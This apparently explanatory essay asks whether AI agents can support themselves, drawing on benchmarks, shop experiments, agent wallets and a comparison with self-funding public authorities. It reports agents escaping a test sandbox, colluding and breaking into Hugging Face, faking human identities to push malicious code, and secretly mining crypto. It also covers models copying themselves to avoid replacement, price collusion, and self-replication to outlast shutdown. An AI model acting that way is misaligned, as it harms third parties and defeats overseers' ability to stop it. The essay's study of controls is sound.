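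Software tests show how large that difference can be. In Google's *Android Bench 2.0*, Claude Opus 5.5 got an average of 85.6 percent of the way through long app-building tasks but passed only 37.3 percent of them. Google reports that a full run of 30 tasks with this model cost an average of $1,150. That is about $38 per attempt and $103 per success, including $64 for failed attempts. A customer might well pay more than $103 for a working app, so programming could be one of the first kinds of work in which an agent breaks even.

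### Simulated and real shops

Freelance benchmarks test single projects, but a business also has to survive from month to month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model chooses stock, sets prices, and deals with refund requests and dishonest suppliers. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

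In a later version, three models ran competing machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, though competition may have lowered what each model could earn.

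Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let models run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in its first phase, in 2025, partly because staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures then largely eliminated weeks with a negative margin. One useful change was making the model look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

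The shop still depended on people to stock the shelves, approve purchases and step in when the model was about to sign an onion contract that a 1958 law prohibits. Its customers were the developer's employees. Anthropic reports profit margins on the goods but not the cost of running the models, so the experiment does not show that the shop could have paid for its own compute.

A similar machine in a newspaper's office did worse. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke.

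Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the office experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. One of them, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but got their schedules wrong and ordered too much stock. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with no sign outside, no price tags and many candles.

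Andon Market's early revenue was only $2,000, according to the trade article *When an AI agent opens a new store*. One founder thought Luna could do each task separately but might lack a sense of strategy. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. Rent, wages and stock probably cost far more than compute in such a shop. Andon Market therefore tests whether a model can manage a business, which is much harder than earning $16 a day.

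### Agents told to support themselves

Several people have given an agent a little money and told it to keep itself running. On February 2, 2026, a friend of the project gave an agent called Kai a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency. Kai had to cover its costs or eventually shut down. *Day 12 as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), a post under the agent's name, reports that Kai had no revenue after 12 days.

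Kai had looked for work on sites that offer AI agents bounties, or fixed payments for a task. Most of the bounties paid only in reputation, and the few that paid money had each drawn 50 to more than 180 proposals. Kai also built an email service for other agents but was its only user. The post concludes that agents were mostly competing with one another for little money, and that the way to earn money was to solve problems for people.

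A better documented case is Sami, one of six agents in a Japanese experiment on artificial life. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave the agents internet access and no task except to keep themselves going. The agents started with $600 and were to run until they had spent it. None earned enough to continue, so from May 9 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

This fits the model of income and savings. In an early post, sami-openlife put the agent's costs at $12 to $15 a day, close to the example above. At that rate, $600 with no income lasts 40 to 50 days, and the allowance began around Sami's 47th day.

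Later posts on the agent's blog give much higher costs. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent, writing as samiopenlife, described a budget of $30 a day, which comes to exactly $2,370 over 79 days. But *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* had given the same total four days earlier, and *What $15 a Day Buys You* had put the cost at $870 after 58 days. The researchers' figures imply about $1,100 by day 79 (the original $600 plus a month of allowance), so the $2,370 is probably too high.

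Accounts of the agents' income also differ. According to the blog, a client paid $50 for a bot in the second week. Masumori and colleagues write that no agent earned income independently until mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of Sami's essays. They may have left out the bot because they considered it an assigned task.

Sami was not supporting itself in mid-June. According to the researchers, all six agents were running then because of the allowance, and the $5 sale would have paid for eight hours of it. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* claims that five of the agents ran out of money while Sami survived by freelancing, but warns that the story comes from a single thread on X. Sami could have earned more since mid-June, but Enterprise DNA gives no figure for its earnings.

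The agents had human help as well as money. The researchers opened accounts for them, repaired failures and built tools the agents asked for. They also removed default instructions that discouraged the agents from acting unprompted or acquiring resources. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but this brought in hardly any money.

Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Models that solve assigned problems well are much worse at finding problems worth solving. The internet also offers agents few ways to earn money. According to the blog, one site banned the agent Sami after it had posted articles for about 30 days, another suspended its account, and a job market rejected all its bids.

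### Why these reports are a poor sample

Kai and Sami are known because they publish, which was part of how they tried to earn money. Sami, for example, ends its post about its losses by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays. They are therefore not a random sample of the agents that people have set up to earn money. An agent that failed in its first week without publishing anything would leave little trace, and the owner of a profitable agent would have good reason not to reveal its method to competitors. These two cases could therefore make agents look better or worse at earning money than they are.

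Some reports are more favorable. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, more than the $16 in the example, though the income might not last if platforms treat mass posting as spam. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet, which the BBC called a crypto millionaire in a headline. They write that most agents of this kind depend on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value comes mainly from attention. A windfall from speculation can pay for compute for years, but it is weak evidence that an agent can earn a steady income.

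In a fairer test, researchers would decide in advance which agents to follow and publish every result. One team has sought money for such a trial through the funding site Manifund. The team would launch ten agents running on different models, observe them for up to six months, test five preregistered hypotheses and publish a record of every transaction.

### What payment records show

Payment records include agents that nobody writes about. The most widely used payment system for agents is x402, which makes payment part of an ordinary web request. A program requests data, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed payment. An intermediary then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger.

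In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a report by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million in total, or roughly 26 cents each on average. The total fell to $25.62 million after Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

The remaining payments could still come from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record as agents, so Hodge applied two tests. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either a listing in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Of the $25.62 million, about $1.9 million (7.5 percent) came from agents by the looser test, and about $150,000 (0.6 percent) by the stricter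 one. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price.

Other researchers also distrust the headline numbers. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted volume since May 2025 at only about $15 million. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of settlements cannot measure adoption, because interested parties can manufacture settlements.

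These records show spending, so they only indirectly indicate what agents earn. An agent could also sell to people through other payment systems, as Sami did with its book. Still, the records suggest that agents cannot yet support themselves by selling to one another. Hodge estimates that agents spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026. If all of that money had gone to other agents, it would have supported 11 to 24 of them at Sami's allowance of $15 a day.

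### How near break-even is

None of the documented agents covered its full costs for months without a sponsor. Judging by the benchmark figures, though, an agent with a steady supply of clients could be close to breaking even in some kinds of work. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent could survive by doing one narrow type of job or by working only when it was profitable.

The second possibility matters because an agent can cut its costs in a way that a bridge authority cannot. Sami at first woke every five minutes, which on some nights used up most of its daily budget, so the researchers made it wake less often. In the example above, an agent that stopped calling the model would pay only $1 a day for hosting. Savings of $600 would last more than a year and a half, compared with 38 days of full activity on Carbon. Occasional income could keep such an agent in existence, although it would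 be idle most of the time.

Falling prices would also help. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, a model that its developer says can run for about a dollar an hour. But prices sometimes rise, as Google's December increase shows, and the strongest models can cost so much more per task that the savings disappear. The testers, for instance, gave Fable 5 three times the budget of Opus 4.8.

Rising ability has been the larger change so far. The best score on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in about nine months. Fable 5 would need to do only about 60 percent better to cover its full $150 budget at the average price. The models released since July may already do that well.

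But anyone can rent the same model, so an improvement also helps an agent's competitors. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in twelve, the agent must charge $600 per success to break even. If the success rate doubles, it can charge $300, and so can every other agent that uses the model. Clients could also run the model themselves. This competition would push prices down toward costs, leaving agents little to save.

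Some rivals would charge even less, because agents with sponsors can work for free to build a reputation, as many did on the bounty sites Kai tried. Unlike a company, though, a self-funded agent has no investors to pay, so it can carry on indefinitely without a profit.

Illegal work might pay better than honest work, and Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue could drift toward it. A research team affiliated with Alibaba found an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency without authorization during training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

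The first agents to break even through ordinary work will therefore probably have thin margins. An agent that barely covered its costs on Gemini 4 Carbon in November would have started losing about $6 a day when the model's price doubled. With $600 in savings, it would have had about 100 days to switch to a cheaper model or find more work.

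## What an AI agent needs besides income

Triborough had toll income but could not get federal permission for its bridge to the Battery, and an AI agent with money would face the same kind of problem. It would need somewhere to keep the money, a company willing to rent it compute, a model to run, and someone who can legally own its earnings and sign its contracts. Other people control all of these things, and most of those people can refuse to provide them.

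### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first, a sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it. At the second, the agent controls its own funds and covers its costs, but its host can still shut it down no matter how much money the agent has.

At the third level, an agent can start copies of itself on other hosts and pass on its memory, so losing one host does not end it. Qu and colleagues think this becomes practical when the agent starts copies faster than others shut them down. Suppose an agent has ten copies and hosts remove three a week. If it starts two a week, the last copy is gone after ten weeks, but if it starts four, the number grows. At the fourth level, the agent can also change its own strategy, tools and code, for example when a website it earns from changes its rules.

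Comparing the two rates makes sense only if hosts find the copies one at a time. Ten copies on ten hosts would all stop at once if they used the same developer's model and the developer cut them off. The copies might also share a wallet. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the developer sets up the wallet and can hold the copies back by withdrawing the funds. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones. Running ten active copies of the agent in the earlier example would cost about $160 a day on Gemini 4 Carbon, and they would have to find ten times as much work as one copy.

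Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent has reached the fourth level, though they think one could soon. No agent in the documented attempts at self-support is known to have stayed at even the second level for months.

### A place to hold money

Banks have to check who their customers are, and an agent has no legal identity to show them. Sami, the agent in the Japanese experiment, used accounts that the researchers had opened for it. But anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable such a wallet through the payment network itself.

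But a wallet secures only the money in it. Pearson argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that wealth outside the ordinary financial system is partly trapped, because its holder cannot use it to buy property or enforce contracts. People sell compute, hardware and energy for ordinary money, so an agent with another currency has to find someone to exchange it.

Several companies introduced payment accounts for agents in 2026. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched one in June, which Riley (2026) describes in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*. Users connect an existing Coinbase account, set spending limits and decide how much the agent may do on its own. They can ask the agent for a single recommendation or leave it to run a trading strategy. Coinbase says the agent can work from a separate portfolio, with no access to the user's other holdings.

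Products based on payment cards involve the user more often. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and hides the user's card details from the agent (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). It launched first for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with, for example, a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The payment company Stripe similarly requires a person to review each request before the agent gets a single-use card (*Giving agents the ability to pay*).

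Visa's agent wallet, Visa CLI, also lets agents earn money. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa announced a new version on November 22. Faisal's *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (2026) describes how it works. A US cardholder enters a card and confirms a code from the bank, and Visa then lists the agent in a directory that businesses can check. The agent can take on tasks such as making short video ads or composing music, and is paid in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. It can spend its earnings on online services that charge per request.

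| Product | Person behind the agent | What limits spending | Can the agent earn through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | Holder of a Coinbase account | Limits the user sets | Yes, by trading |
| Stripe's wallet for agents | The consumer | The consumer approves each request | No |
| ChatGPT Wallet | ChatGPT Pro subscriber with a US card | The user approves each purchase | No |
| Visa CLI | US cardholder | A separate limit for each agent | Yes, from paid tasks |

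Visa CLI comes closest to self-funding, but only the owner can add or withdraw money. In the model of income and savings, the agent has an income *R*, while the owner can take the savings *S* at any time, much as New York took Triborough's surplus. The wallet is still an invitation-only experiment. Visa also warns that checking a card is less thorough than the full identity check banks perform on customers, and doesn't show how good an agent's work is.

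The named owner of an account may not be paying attention. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and Stripe plans to let people choose when agents can pay without further approval. An agent that earns money in its owner's wallet and spends within a standing limit might keep running after its owner has forgotten about it. A court could still find the owner, but nobody would be deciding whether the agent should continue.

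### Compute and models

The seller of compute has the most direct power over an agent, because it can switch the agent off for breaking the seller's rules as well as for not paying.

Payment companies want to make compute easier for agents to buy. Coinbase says its accounts will soon support compute purchases. Visa and OpenAI agreed in June to connect their systems, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that coding agents might eventually buy compute this way. Users could cap the spending, restrict which sellers the agent may use and require approval. This would remove a practical obstacle to agents covering their own costs, but the purchase would still go through a person's account.

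Qu and colleagues think central control by cloud companies and governments would make persistent agents rarer without eliminating them, since agents could run with different providers or in different countries. They disagree with people who argue that such control could prevent persistent agents altogether. Pearson similarly expects checks by compute sellers to work best while a few large firms own most of the compute. Such checks would miss an agent that runs on private hardware, but someone still has to house the machine and supply it with electricity, and that person can unplug it.

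An agent also needs a model. Pearson describes an agent as a loop, a short program that calls a model again and again. The loop can run on a cheap server while the model runs in its developer's data center. The developer can raise the price, limit use or close the account. If it closes the account, the agent's savings will not help unless the agent can use another model.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because its users have their own copies of the files. But an agent that switches to one has to find compute for the model as well as for the loop, so it depends more on whoever supplies the compute. The $1 a day for hosting in the example would not rent a chip that could run a large model.

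| Where the model runs | Who can cut off the agent's use of it |
|---|---|
| The developer's data center | The developer |
| Rented chips, with an open-weight model | The company renting out the chips |
| A private machine, with an open-weight model | Whoever has the machine |

Open-source agent software differs from an open-weight model. Anyone can run the open-source agent OpenClaw on a home computer and connect it to any model. If the owner connects it to a model that a developer hosts, the developer can still cut off the agent's access to that model.

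### Legal standing

Triborough was a corporation, so it could own bridges, borrow money and sign contracts, and courts enforced its promises to lenders. An AI agent has none of these rights. Pearson writes that agents cannot legally hold assets today. If a customer refuses to pay an agent for its work, or a compute seller keeps the agent's deposit, the agent cannot sue. A person or company has to sue instead, and also has the better legal claim to the money.

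When an agent does harm, courts likewise look for a person or company to hold responsible. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" when there is no useful way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This could happen if its owner dies or if the company that formally owns it cannot pay claims. An agent can be untethered without having an income, but it would then usually run out of compute.

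Governments disagree about whether to give agents legal standing. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, and the European Commission later shelved it. A handful of U.S. states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. In 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. Pearson still described this as a proposal later that year.

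The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such an agent accountable, since it would have no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei answered that an agent that valued its survival or resources would fear bankruptcy and confiscation. His answer addresses the point about money, because an agent with a company would have some to lose. But Pearson notes that the company and the agent are separate. A court could close the company while the program that ran it continued elsewhere, perhaps with some of the company's resources.

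The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib try to connect the two through an "Algorithmic Corporation," or A-Corp. They start from the problem that AI agents are hard to count, since one program can call several models and several programs can share a model. They would create a legal entity without settling how to count the agents behind it. An official body would issue the corporation a digital certificate, and anyone acting for it would have to present the certificate and sign with a matching secret key. The corporation would hold the money, so agents that relied on it would have a reason to protect it.

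An A-Corp also has an identifiable human owner on record. The agent would have property and could make contracts, but a person would stand behind it, as with Visa's wallet. The idea is therefore of limited use for untethered agents, which by definition have no such person. Pearson also worries that an agent could use many corporations, so that punishing one would matter little. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries, because doing so would hinder its business. Pearson doubts that splitting up would hinder an agent without a large internal organization in the same way.

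Qu and colleagues consider a narrower kind of legal personality, which would let people sue or fine an agent and require it to carry insurance. They warn that the agent's makers could use this to avoid blame, so they would keep those who deploy the agent or profit from it liable too. They also want courts to be able to freeze the agent's funds. That would be hard if the funds were in a wallet that nobody can disable, but a court could more easily order a bank or exchange to freeze them.

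In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI systems property rights. They argue that an agent with its own goals and no lawful way to pursue them would have a strong incentive to disempower people before people shut it down. On this view, complete dependence on a sponsor could itself be dangerous. The argument assumes that the agent has its own goals, and the events of 2026 left people disagreeing about whether current agents do.

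### The breakouts of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Furze (2026) explains in *Rogue AI* that the company had relaxed some safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the internet. The isolation failed, and agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the test had 898 puzzles, and about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model.

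Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that an investigation by the evaluation group METR found that 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week on one message board alone. The agents had found a general method for working out the answer to any puzzle in the test, whereas Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that they were stealing the answers.

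Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had acted against real people and organizations during its tests using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One agent invented human identities and tried to persuade a volunteer on an open-source software project to accept malicious code. OpenAI's agents had also used an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks.

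Many commentators rejected the word "rogue" for this behavior. Techdirt calls it an unhelpful way of treating software as human. Experts quoted in *AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) attribute the behavior to models relentlessly pursuing their assigned tasks. METR's findings support this reading of the Hugging Face attack, since the agents were trying to score well on a test. By contrast, Haggstrom's *Going rogue* calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI may be approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of ability.

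These views are compatible because one concerns the agents' motives and the other their abilities. Jacqui Muller, a computer science researcher whom Mawson interviewed, was most worried that a model could combine several methods of attack and cross from one organization's systems to another's without a person directing each step. An agent with no wish for independence might still resist losing its money or its host because it could not finish its task without them. People can also give an agent the task of surviving, as the researchers did with Sami.

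None of these agents supported itself outside its developer's control. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had already broken into other people's systems and escaped from their test environments. He classed full escape as hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby." At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into four kinds of failure, none of them a self-supporting escape: the Hugging Face breakout, a misconfigured test involving Anthropic, a problem of misplaced trust involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study.

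The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached far across the internet, but they still ran on models that OpenAI served. They remained at the first level described by Qu and colleagues, where the sponsor can stop an agent by shutting it down, but OpenAI first had to notice what they were doing. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, its victims might have no developer to call and would have to find its operator or host. Furze mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents.

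## Which controls carry over to AI agents

The direct comparison below between self-funding AI agents and self-funding public authorities appears to be new. The closest published work is *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which concerns AI companies. It collects fifty older ways of letting someone refuse, check or stop a decision, including the power of the purse and the sunset clause. It treats the power of the purse as something investors could use against AI companies, and does not discuss agents with their own income. An online discussion of AI alignment also mentioned Robert Moses as a capable man whose aims diverged from the public's, but it covered his motives and methods rather than his toll revenue.

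The remedies that worked on public bodies relied on a sponsor who still had some power over the body. An AI agent with an owner has such a sponsor, but an untethered agent, which has no accountable person behind it, may not.

### Earnings, surpluses and savings

Most federal agencies must deposit their receipts in the Treasury and then ask Congress for money. An owner can copy this rule by having customers pay the owner, who then gives the agent an allowance. The agent's own income *R* is then zero, however much its work earns. Qu and colleagues describe something close to this, a developer's wallet that all copies of an agent pay into and draw on.

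The rule works only if the agent's owner controls the account that receives the money. Even after the 1849 law, some federal officials who collected public money themselves kept holding it. The rule also has to cover payment in kind, such as compute credits. Congress needed a separate ban to stop outsiders from paying a federal agency's bills.

New York took only Triborough's surplus. Qu and colleagues describe a similar "taxation" model, in which each copy of an agent has a private wallet and shares a second one with the developer. Once the private balance passes a threshold, the agent moves part of its surplus to the shared wallet.

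The size of that part matters a lot. Suppose an agent costs $16 a day to run, as in the earlier example, earns $26 a day and already has the threshold amount of $600. The table shows its position a year later.

| Share of daily profit the developer takes | Savings after a year | Time it could run with no income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,250 | 266 days |
| Half | $2,425 | 152 days |
| All | $600 | 38 days |

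A partial tax slows the growth of an agent's savings but doesn't limit them. Taking all the profit does limit them, as does a cap like the one Congress put on the Federal Reserve's surplus fund. A cap works only if someone can count all of an agent's accounts and copies, since ten copies with $600 each hold $6,000 in total. An owner who pays for the copies can count them. There may be nobody who can do this count for an untethered agent, which also has no sponsor to receive its surplus.

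A sponsor that takes an agent's surplus may come to rely on it, as New York did with Triborough's tolls, and be less willing to stop the agent. A developer who collects $10 a day from each of 1,000 copies of an agent receives $3.65 million a year, and would lose that income by shutting them down.

### Borrowing

An owner could keep a veto over an agent's borrowing, like the one New York's Public Authorities Control Board has over many authorities. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) sorts financial agents' actions into four levels: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting autonomously. A trading agent that needs approval submits only orders a person has accepted, while an autonomous one trades and adapts by itself. An owner could let an agent buy routine services autonomously but require approval for every loan.

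Lenders would probably support this rule because they want a borrower they can sue. For the same reason, an untethered agent would struggle to get an ordinary loan. It could instead sell a cryptocurrency token, as many agents with their own wallets do, and would not have to repay the buyers. A rule that covered only debt would not apply to money raised this way.

### Replacing the model

New York changed the people who ran Triborough and left its bridges, debts and contracts in place. An owner can similarly replace an agent's model and keep the agent's accounts and customers. This is much easier than removing Moses was, since a model has no term of office and no popular following.

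But Moses took his ambitions and knowledge with him when he left. A new model would read the old agent's stored notes and instructions, and might continue its plans. In their August 2026 essay on untethered agents, Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen describe whatever makes an agent's decisions as a shifting combination of model, code and context. They worry that a penalty may therefore miss the part that made the decision. An owner who replaces only the model could miss it too, and should also review the agent's memory and instructions.

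Cowen and Pearson cite 2024 experiments by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, in which models facing replacement occasionally tried to overwrite their successors or copy themselves to another server. Researchers dispute how well these staged tests predict ordinary behavior. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code that forbids its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues support that rule but point out that it does not specify who decides to shut a model down.

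A developer that hosts an untethered agent's model could still replace the model. If the model is open-weight, only someone who controls the agent's software or host could replace it.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry date works even when the sponsor does nothing, so it is useful for an agent whose owner has died or forgotten about it. The idle agent in the earlier example could keep running for more than a year and a half on its savings, but it would stop within a month if its hosting contract ended every 30 days unless the owner personally renewed it.

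Rosenbacke and colleagues want sunset clauses for the standing instructions that people give to agents, because decisions that were right can stop being right. They also compare these instructions with a power of attorney, which must be in writing, name a person, set limits and be revocable, and they say control handed to AI "has none of those four."

A hosting contract can limit an agent's lifespan only if renewal depends on a person. If the contract renews automatically from the agent's own wallet, the agent can keep extending it, just as Triborough could keep extending its own lifespan.

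The owner or host also has to set the expiry date before the owner disappears, just as a state has to reserve its powers over an authority before the authority borrows.

### Registers and audits

Auditors may find an AI agent easier to examine than a public authority, because software can record every step it takes. After OpenAI disclosed the breakout in July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. By contrast, a quarter of the authorities that New York's Authorities Budget Office oversees do not file their reports, and the office cannot get them to.

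Complete records help only once someone understands them. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale no earlier agent could match. Cowen and Pearson expect that AI would have to do much of the checking, which would require people to trust the AI systems that did it.

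An audit also depends on the sponsor to act on its findings. Luitel (2026) makes this point about payment records in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. The records can trace an agent's spending, but they do not help a customer whose agent buys something without approval. A public register lists only the agents that someone has registered, so it provides little information about untethered ones.

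### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it assumes | Agent with an owner | Untethered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings go to the sponsor | The sponsor controls the account customers pay into | Works | No sponsor to receive the money |
| Sponsor takes the surplus | The sponsor can enforce the transfer | Works, but the owner may come to rely on the income | Fails unless a court can reach the funds |
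| Cap on savings | Someone can count all accounts and copies | Works if the owner keeps track of copies | Weak |
| Approval for borrowing | Lenders want someone they can sue | Works if it also covers token sales | Ordinary loans are unlikely, but token sales are possible |
| New model | The sponsor controls the agent's software and memory | Works | A developer can do this only for a model it hosts |
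| Expiring permissions | The agent cannot renew them itself | Works even if the owner does nothing | Works where hosts require a person to renew |
| Registers and audits | Someone reads the records and can act | Gives warning | Reaches mainly agents that register |

All seven remedies can work on an agent with an owner, if the owner uses them. Expiring permissions seem the most promising for an untethered agent, because no one has to find it or decide to stop it.

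### How agents differ from authorities

A government that wanted to control Triborough knew where its bridges were, who sat on its board and which statute had created it. It could appoint new board members, amend the statute or take the bridges if it paid for them. An AI agent may have no fixed assets, officers or charter, which would leave a government much less to act on.

The same features also protected Triborough, because its statute gave it powers and courts enforced its promises to lenders. An agent has no such protection. The company that hosts it can usually close its account without a court's permission, whereas the Port Authority's covenant could have restricted two states for decades.

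An agent's independence would therefore depend on technical facts, such as who holds the key to its wallet and where its model runs. These facts can change overnight, for example when a developer withdraws a model, but a legislature cannot repeal them. It could cap Triborough's debt or rewrite the law on the CFPB's funding, but a statute cannot open an agent's wallet if nobody will hand over the key.

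Agents can also copy themselves, whereas officials had to create each of New York's many authorities. Removing Moses ended his control of Triborough, but shutting down one copy of an agent might leave others running. Cowen and Pearson compare an unreliable off-switch to an antibiotic that kills most bacteria but leaves the resistant ones to multiply. If some copies survive repeated shutdowns, later copies may inherit whatever helped them survive.

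### Who would defend an agent

The banks that defended toll authorities had money at stake and a contract that a court would enforce. People who hold an AI agent's token also have money at stake, so they might pay its hosting bills or campaign against a shutdown, since their tokens could lose their value if the agent stopped. But they would ordinarily have no contract that obliged a host to keep it running.

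An AI agent's customers are less likely to fight to keep it running than the states that sued over the CFPB's funding. Those states relied on the CFPB's complaint system and had no substitute, whereas most customers of an AI agent could hire another one. The developer who shares an agent's wallet has a stronger motive than its customers and, as its owner, could go to court. The company that sells the agent compute also profits when it keeps running.

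Investors could make an agent harder to stop, but they could also make it easier to control. Cowen and Pearson observe that penalties work on companies because people with a stake in the company respond to them. An untethered agent's legal shell might include nobody whom a penalty would affect. If the law held investors responsible for the agent's conduct, they would have a reason to restrain it, and a court would have someone to question.

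This would change if governments let AI agents make binding contracts. An agent could then promise to keep a reserve for its lenders, who could sue to protect it. The Contract Clause also covers private contracts, so a state that later restricted agents might face the same kind of lawsuit New Jersey did. A legislature would be wise to reserve the power to change agents' contract rights before granting them.

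### Control through banks and compute sellers

In the toll cases, an authority's business partners protected it from its sponsor. Several proposals would instead use the firms an AI agent must deal with to enforce the government's rules.

Peter Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, made this case for the payment system in September 2025. He works in the Bank of England's payments division but was giving his own views. Denton argues that payments suit this purpose because officials can count them and because a few large firms can see and block most of them. Banks already do this under the rules on money laundering and sanctions. His options for AI agents include:

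- registering the wallets that agents control;
- limiting the purpose, number or value of their payments;
- flagging unusual payments for review;
- preparing powers to deny service in high-risk situations.

Unlike an audit, limits can stop an agent before it spends the money. Denton cites an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without first asking the journalist using it. He also likes that regulators could relax the limits if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated.

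Denton thinks cutting off access to payments could serve as a "kill switch." In the model of income and savings, this is stronger than refusing a grant, which leaves the agent with its income *R* and savings *S*. Freezing the agent's accounts puts both out of reach, so it can run only until it uses up its prepaid compute. Switzerland froze the Enterprise's accounts in much the same way.

Cryptocurrency weakens this control. Denton argues that most important economic activity still involves the regulated financial system, and that authorities can watch the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. But Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of compute and model access already accept cryptocurrency directly. Controlling those purchases would require rules for the sellers, because rules for banks would not cover them.

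Cowen and Pearson propose such rules for untethered agents as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. An agent would register, receive a digital credential and hold capital that a court could seize if the agent did harm. They hope an agent with something to lose would behave more carefully, as banks did when regulators made them hold more of their own capital.

Nobody can order an untethered agent to register, so compute sellers would have to check for a credential, and anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent might become liable for its conduct. Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Under maritime law, a ship without a flag is presumed unlawful, and law-abiding firms could likewise refuse to serve an unregistered agent.

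The right capital requirement is hard to set. If it is too low, large fines won't deter an agent, because it can't lose more than it has. If it is too high, agents would move to less regulated places. Insurance could cover larger losses, but an insurer needs to know an agent's record, and an agent might abandon its legal identity after a claim. An agent that must have capital before it can register also has to earn or borrow the money while unregistered.

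Cowen and Pearson admit that some agents would find ways to operate outside the system. They write that their scheme catches agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with." They think it could still make such agents more cautious and pay compensation to victims. But they doubt it would deter a malicious agent, and they worry that some agents would come to treat a fine as a price.

The scheme requires agents to have money, but it is compatible with a cap on savings if someone else holds that money. An agent that deposits its $600 with a bank as a bond has just as much to lose but cannot spend the money on compute.

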